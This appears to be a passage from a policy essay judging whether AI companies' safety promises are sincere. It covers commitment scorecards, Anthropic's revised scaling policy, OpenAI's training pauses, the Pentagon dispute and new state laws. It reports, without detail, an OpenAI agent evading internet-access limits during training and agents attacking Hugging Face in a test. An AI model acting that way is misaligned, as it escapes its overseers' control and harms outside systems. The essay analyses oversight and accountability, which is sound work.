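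Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company offers bounties to outsiders who report flaws. They scored all 16 companies using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company and agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

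OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Meta and Amazon (67% each). The average was 53%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. xAI never signed.

Meta's result is a good reason not to treat these scores as a measure of concern. Meta scored higher than ten other signatories, even though its founder has dismissed the danger of an AI takeover for a decade.

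The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Eleven of the 16 scored zero and none got full marks. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The lower figure must be right, because the other five companies each passed at most two of the three questions, which limits the average to 21%. Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared private information with the government. But all 16 had published what their models could do, which also helps companies sell them.

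A zero means only that the researchers found no published evidence. A company might guard its weights well but not publish how, for sound security reasons. Scores can also be too high. Companies that make no audio or images automatically passed the questions about labelling AI-generated media. And because the researchers excluded journalism and leaks, Fortune's evidence that OpenAI had withheld computing power from its safety team could not affect OpenAI's score.

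An insincere company that wanted a high score would do the easiest things on the list and publish documents about them. Even a company with a perfect score might have done everything on the list if it had promised nothing, so Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they changed because of their commitments.

Safety scorecards cover more ground but have a similar weakness. The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of outside experts to grade companies for its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. No company got higher than a D for existential safety, which includes its plans for keeping control of AI smarter than people. The experts relied on public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, and information sharing was one of the six subjects they graded. A secretive company therefore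 loses marks both for its secrecy and for any good practices the experts can't see. Secrecy probably affected the low grades for existential safety less than the other grades, because a company with a convincing plan for controlling superintelligence would have good reason to publish it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, unlike the White House commitments, could require a company to stop work. From September 2023, it set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would need. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause training if it could not provide those safeguards in time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fell behind.

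The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version to contain that promise, with the 2026 version, which took effect on 24 February.

| Situation | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Pause training of equally capable or stronger models until security is adequate | Delay only if Anthropic is clearly in the lead, or if all its serious rivals have strong safeguards |
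| A rival goes ahead without safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own, but must say so | Anthropic makes no promise to hold back alone |
| Someone has to approve the decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy | The same two, plus the board and the trust if the case rests heavily on what rivals are doing |
| Outsiders want to check | A yearly review of whether Anthropic followed its procedures | The same review, public risk reports every three to six months, and outside review of some of them |

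Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models appear before such trials finish. The political climate had turned against regulation, so Anthropic could not expect governments to make its rivals do the same. Some of the safeguards it would need later might also be impossible for one company to build. It cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

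Executives were blunter about competition. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". Firstpost quotes a statement in which Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some conclude that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. He also asks why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

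Anthropic is right about ambiguous tests, because if a company promises to stop at a line that nobody can locate, it can decide for itself whether it has crossed it. Its argument about competition is weaker. A footnote in the old policy already made an exception for cases where a rival had crossed, or was about to cross, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic also acknowledges in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful rivals went ahead, had not yet arisen, so it could have kept the old promise until it did.

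An insincere company could more easily have kept the promise and defined the higher levels so loosely that it never had to pause. Anthropic wrote that doing so would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It accepted hostile headlines instead, which counts somewhat in its favour. But it may also have had a legal reason to avoid a promise it expected to break. California's SB 53, which had taken effect the previous month, bars developers from making misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. Anthropic did not list this among its reasons.

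Competitive pressure explains the change better than bad faith does, since Anthropic had written an exception for such pressure into the earlier policy. But its record of keeping the promise until then is also weak evidence of concern, because *K* was low. Anthropic put the third level of safeguards in place in May 2025 at what it called reasonable cost, and rewrote the policy before it reached the levels it expected to be much harder, where *K* would have risen. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, an earlier critique, had argued that the policy never strictly required a pause and that Anthropic would probably not pause in practice.

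Anthropic has been candid about small failures. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one set of tests three days late and had run some others without basic techniques for drawing out what a model could do. No outsider would have noticed a three-day delay, so an insincere company could have kept quiet. However, Anthropic also responded by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six.

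### New goals and a pause nobody had promised

Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes safety goals and grades itself on them. In February it set out to build an automated system that would find ways round its biological-weapons filters at least as well as all participants in its public bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished in October, almost three months early. The company had been only moderately confident of success, so the goal was not trivial. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, and better filters also make its models easier to sell.

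Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, that the company would wait longer if its safeguards weren't good enough by January, and that staff had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. An insincere company would have little reason to delay, unless it expected the announcement to help it win the slower pace and the laws Amodei was asking for. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading that day. A one-day movement can have many causes, but investors evidently did not regard the delay as a disaster.

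Amodei also recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successors, but adopted a wait of only 14 days at Anthropic. The gap gives a rough idea of how much Anthropic will do alone and how much it will do only if others join in.

The conditional promises in the new policy may soon be tested. They apply to a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. In November METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and now assesses Anthropic's, found that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If METR was measuring the same thing, Anthropic was just short of the threshold. Anthropic has promised that once it crosses the threshold, it will delay development as needed if it has a clear lead. But it also decides whether it has a clear lead, and it may end the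 delay when it believes the lead is gone.

In his November essay Amodei made a simpler promise. He believes AI can be built safely, and wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Nobody outside the company could show that he had broken this promise, because it depends entirely on what he and his colleagues believe.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training twice in the late summer of 2026. The first pause came after its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July. On 7 August the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it was developing, had critical hacking abilities, and it paused some of the work, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. "Critical" is the highest danger level in OpenAI's safety framework, which requires safeguards for such models even during development.

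OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited both events on 18 August. The company had stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release, but only for two weeks, and some of the work had resumed by the time it told the public. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) adds that the company moved resources into safety work.

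IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the second pause began after an agent in a training run got round OpenAI's limits on internet access and reached a public chatbot on 20 September. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that OpenAI abandoned the affected run and would start a new one, that ChatGPT and its other public products kept working, and that the company did not rule out further pauses.

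The pause after the September incident is better evidence of concern than the one after the Hugging Face attack. The attack was public and embarrassing, so even an insincere company would have wanted to be seen doing something. The September incident was less serious and happened inside OpenAI, so an insincere company could have closed the gap, said nothing and carried on without pausing.

Both pauses came at inconvenient times. 刘 reports that OpenAI's revenue grew from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, when Anthropic's was above $11.5 billion, and that some of OpenAI's investors were disappointed. But OpenAI gave up no immediate sales. Altman said in August that new models would still arrive soon and that the delay would affect later releases.

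Sceptics suspected that the pause was marketing, or a respectable excuse for stopping a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the sceptics were right, because they see only the announcement and the pause itself. The company could help by showing an independent examiner the run's results from before the pause, since stopping a run that was going well would have been a real sacrifice.

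OpenAI's lasting changes are more informative than the pauses. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, 刘 reports, and it will keep using that power for as long as the company runs the system. In October OpenAI also said that its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). An insincere company might adopt such measures too, to avoid another attack on somebody else's systems and the lawsuits that could follow. But it would be tempted to relax them once public attention moved on, so the evidence of sincerity will be stronger if OpenAI still has them in a few years.

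### The Pentagon's ultimatum

Anthropic faced a more expensive test in the same week that it dropped its promise to pause. In July 2025 it had signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government would not accept restrictions on lawful use. In late February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a hostile state might exploit. Anthropic refused, and he carried out the threat. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said it included similar limits.

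The contract was worth less than 1.5% of Anthropic's annualized revenue at the time. The label was a far greater threat to the business, because defence contractors might have to stop using Claude as well. Anthropic told a court that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue, though it had a reason to estimate high because it was suing over the loss.

An insincere company would probably have agreed to vague wording that let both sides claim victory. Anthropic had some commercial reasons to refuse, since its staff might have rebelled if it had given in, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store that weekend. But it could not have counted on the downloads, and it knew what the government was threatening when it refused. This is some of the best evidence that Anthropic will accept a large loss on principle.

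It is weaker evidence that the company fears an AI catastrophe, because someone who thought extinction was science fiction might still object to mass surveillance. Amodei's argument about weapons was more relevant, because he said today's models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets on their own.

Courts have disagreed about the government's conduct toward Anthropic. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models after delivery was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood. The judges in both cases were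 examining the government's reasons and powers, so neither decision settles whether the company was sincere.

Anthropic's two decisions that February both fit the formula, though they look inconsistent. By its own account, pausing alone would have let rivals overtake it without making the world safer, so *K* was high and *V* was low. Refusing the Pentagon was expensive too, but *V* was higher because the refusal kept Claude out of uses that Anthropic objected to, whatever its rivals did.

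### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google and xAI were among 16 companies that promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Google DeepMind had already published one earlier in May, and it updated the framework on 4 February 2025, before the deadline. The promise was easy to keep because the framework left Google to judge its own models, and an insincere company would have kept the promise too.

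On the same day, Google removed its 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies and governments should work together to protect national security. Dropping the pledge could be an honest response to changed circumstances, but it also allowed Google to compete for military contracts. Unlike Anthropic a year later, Google had faced no public threat when it gave up the restriction.

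In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing a safety report on it, although it had told the White House that it would publish one with every significant new model. Google said that the release had been experimental. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused it of breaking its word. The episode came after the cut-off that Wang and colleagues used, so it didn't affect Google's score of 77%. The delay looks more like hurry under competitive pressure than deceit, since Google did publish the report. But by calling a widely available model "experimental", a company can decide for itself when its promise applies.

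xAI met the Paris deadline only with a draft, which covered unspecified future models. It said it would publish a finished policy within three months, missed that deadline in May 2025 and published one in August. Writing a policy takes a few people a few weeks. *K* was therefore tiny, and competitive pressure is a poor excuse. The most likely explanations are disorganisation and indifference. Neither shows that Musk's old fear of AI was fake, but outsiders have little reason to think that it governs how xAI works.

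In March 2024, Musk promised that xAI would release the weights of its Grok model that week, and it did. He had just sued OpenAI for abandoning openness, so he had a strong interest in keeping his word whatever he thought about safety. People who worry about dangerous models spreading might also have preferred him to break the promise.

### Making promises checkable

California, New York and Illinois have begun to turn some of these voluntary practices into legal requirements. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will set a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, starting in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits from 2028.

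OpenAI told the public about its September incident five days after it happened. That would have met a 15-day deadline but missed a 72-hour one, if the law covered that kind of incident. Reporting duties matter most for companies that would rather not disclose incidents, but a regulator may struggle to notice when a company fails to report. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, which helps regulators learn of unreported incidents.

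These laws mostly hold a company to its own framework, which the company can rewrite. SB 53 requires a developer that makes an important change to publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. Anthropic did both in February, so the law would not have stopped it from dropping its promise. The fines are also small. California can impose up to $1 million for each violation, and Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Companies are more likely to fear bad publicity, angry staff or a shareholder lawsuit than these fines.

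Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether the $500 million revenue threshold in the California and New York laws spares them the costs. The threshold could also miss a dangerous company. Safe Superintelligence, for example, plans to sell nothing at first, so its revenue could stay below $500 million until very late.

Evaluators who work inside a company can see decisions while staff are still making them, whereas a yearly audit will mostly catch problems after they have happened. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and Amodei wants every leading developer to give such evaluators access similar to an employee's. Evaluators with that access could check what outsiders have had to guess, such as whether a paused training run had been going well or how much computing power a safety team received.

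An evaluator also needs to be free to criticise the company. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers of its risk reports from having a financial stake in the company or close personal relationships with its staff, and lets them publish their disagreements. Anthropic says its trust has had to approve the choice of reviewers since April 2026. But evaluators still work at the company's invitation and may soften their criticism to keep their access. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that governments and industry make sure evaluators have enough funding and access, and that the government be able to block a model that poses a serious risk of catastrophe. Evaluators with a legal right of access and independent funding would have much less to lose by publishing bad news.

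Better checks would also change how much a kept promise reveals about a company's sincerity. Suppose a broken promise costs a company 20 if outsiders discover it, and the chance of discovery is one in four. The expected penalty is then 5, as in the first example, so an insincere company will break a promise that costs 8 to keep. If audits raise the chance of discovery to three in four, the expected penalty rises to 15 and the insincere company will keep the promise. Outsiders can then no longer use the promise to tell which companies are sincere, but they will be safer because even insincere companies will take the precaution.
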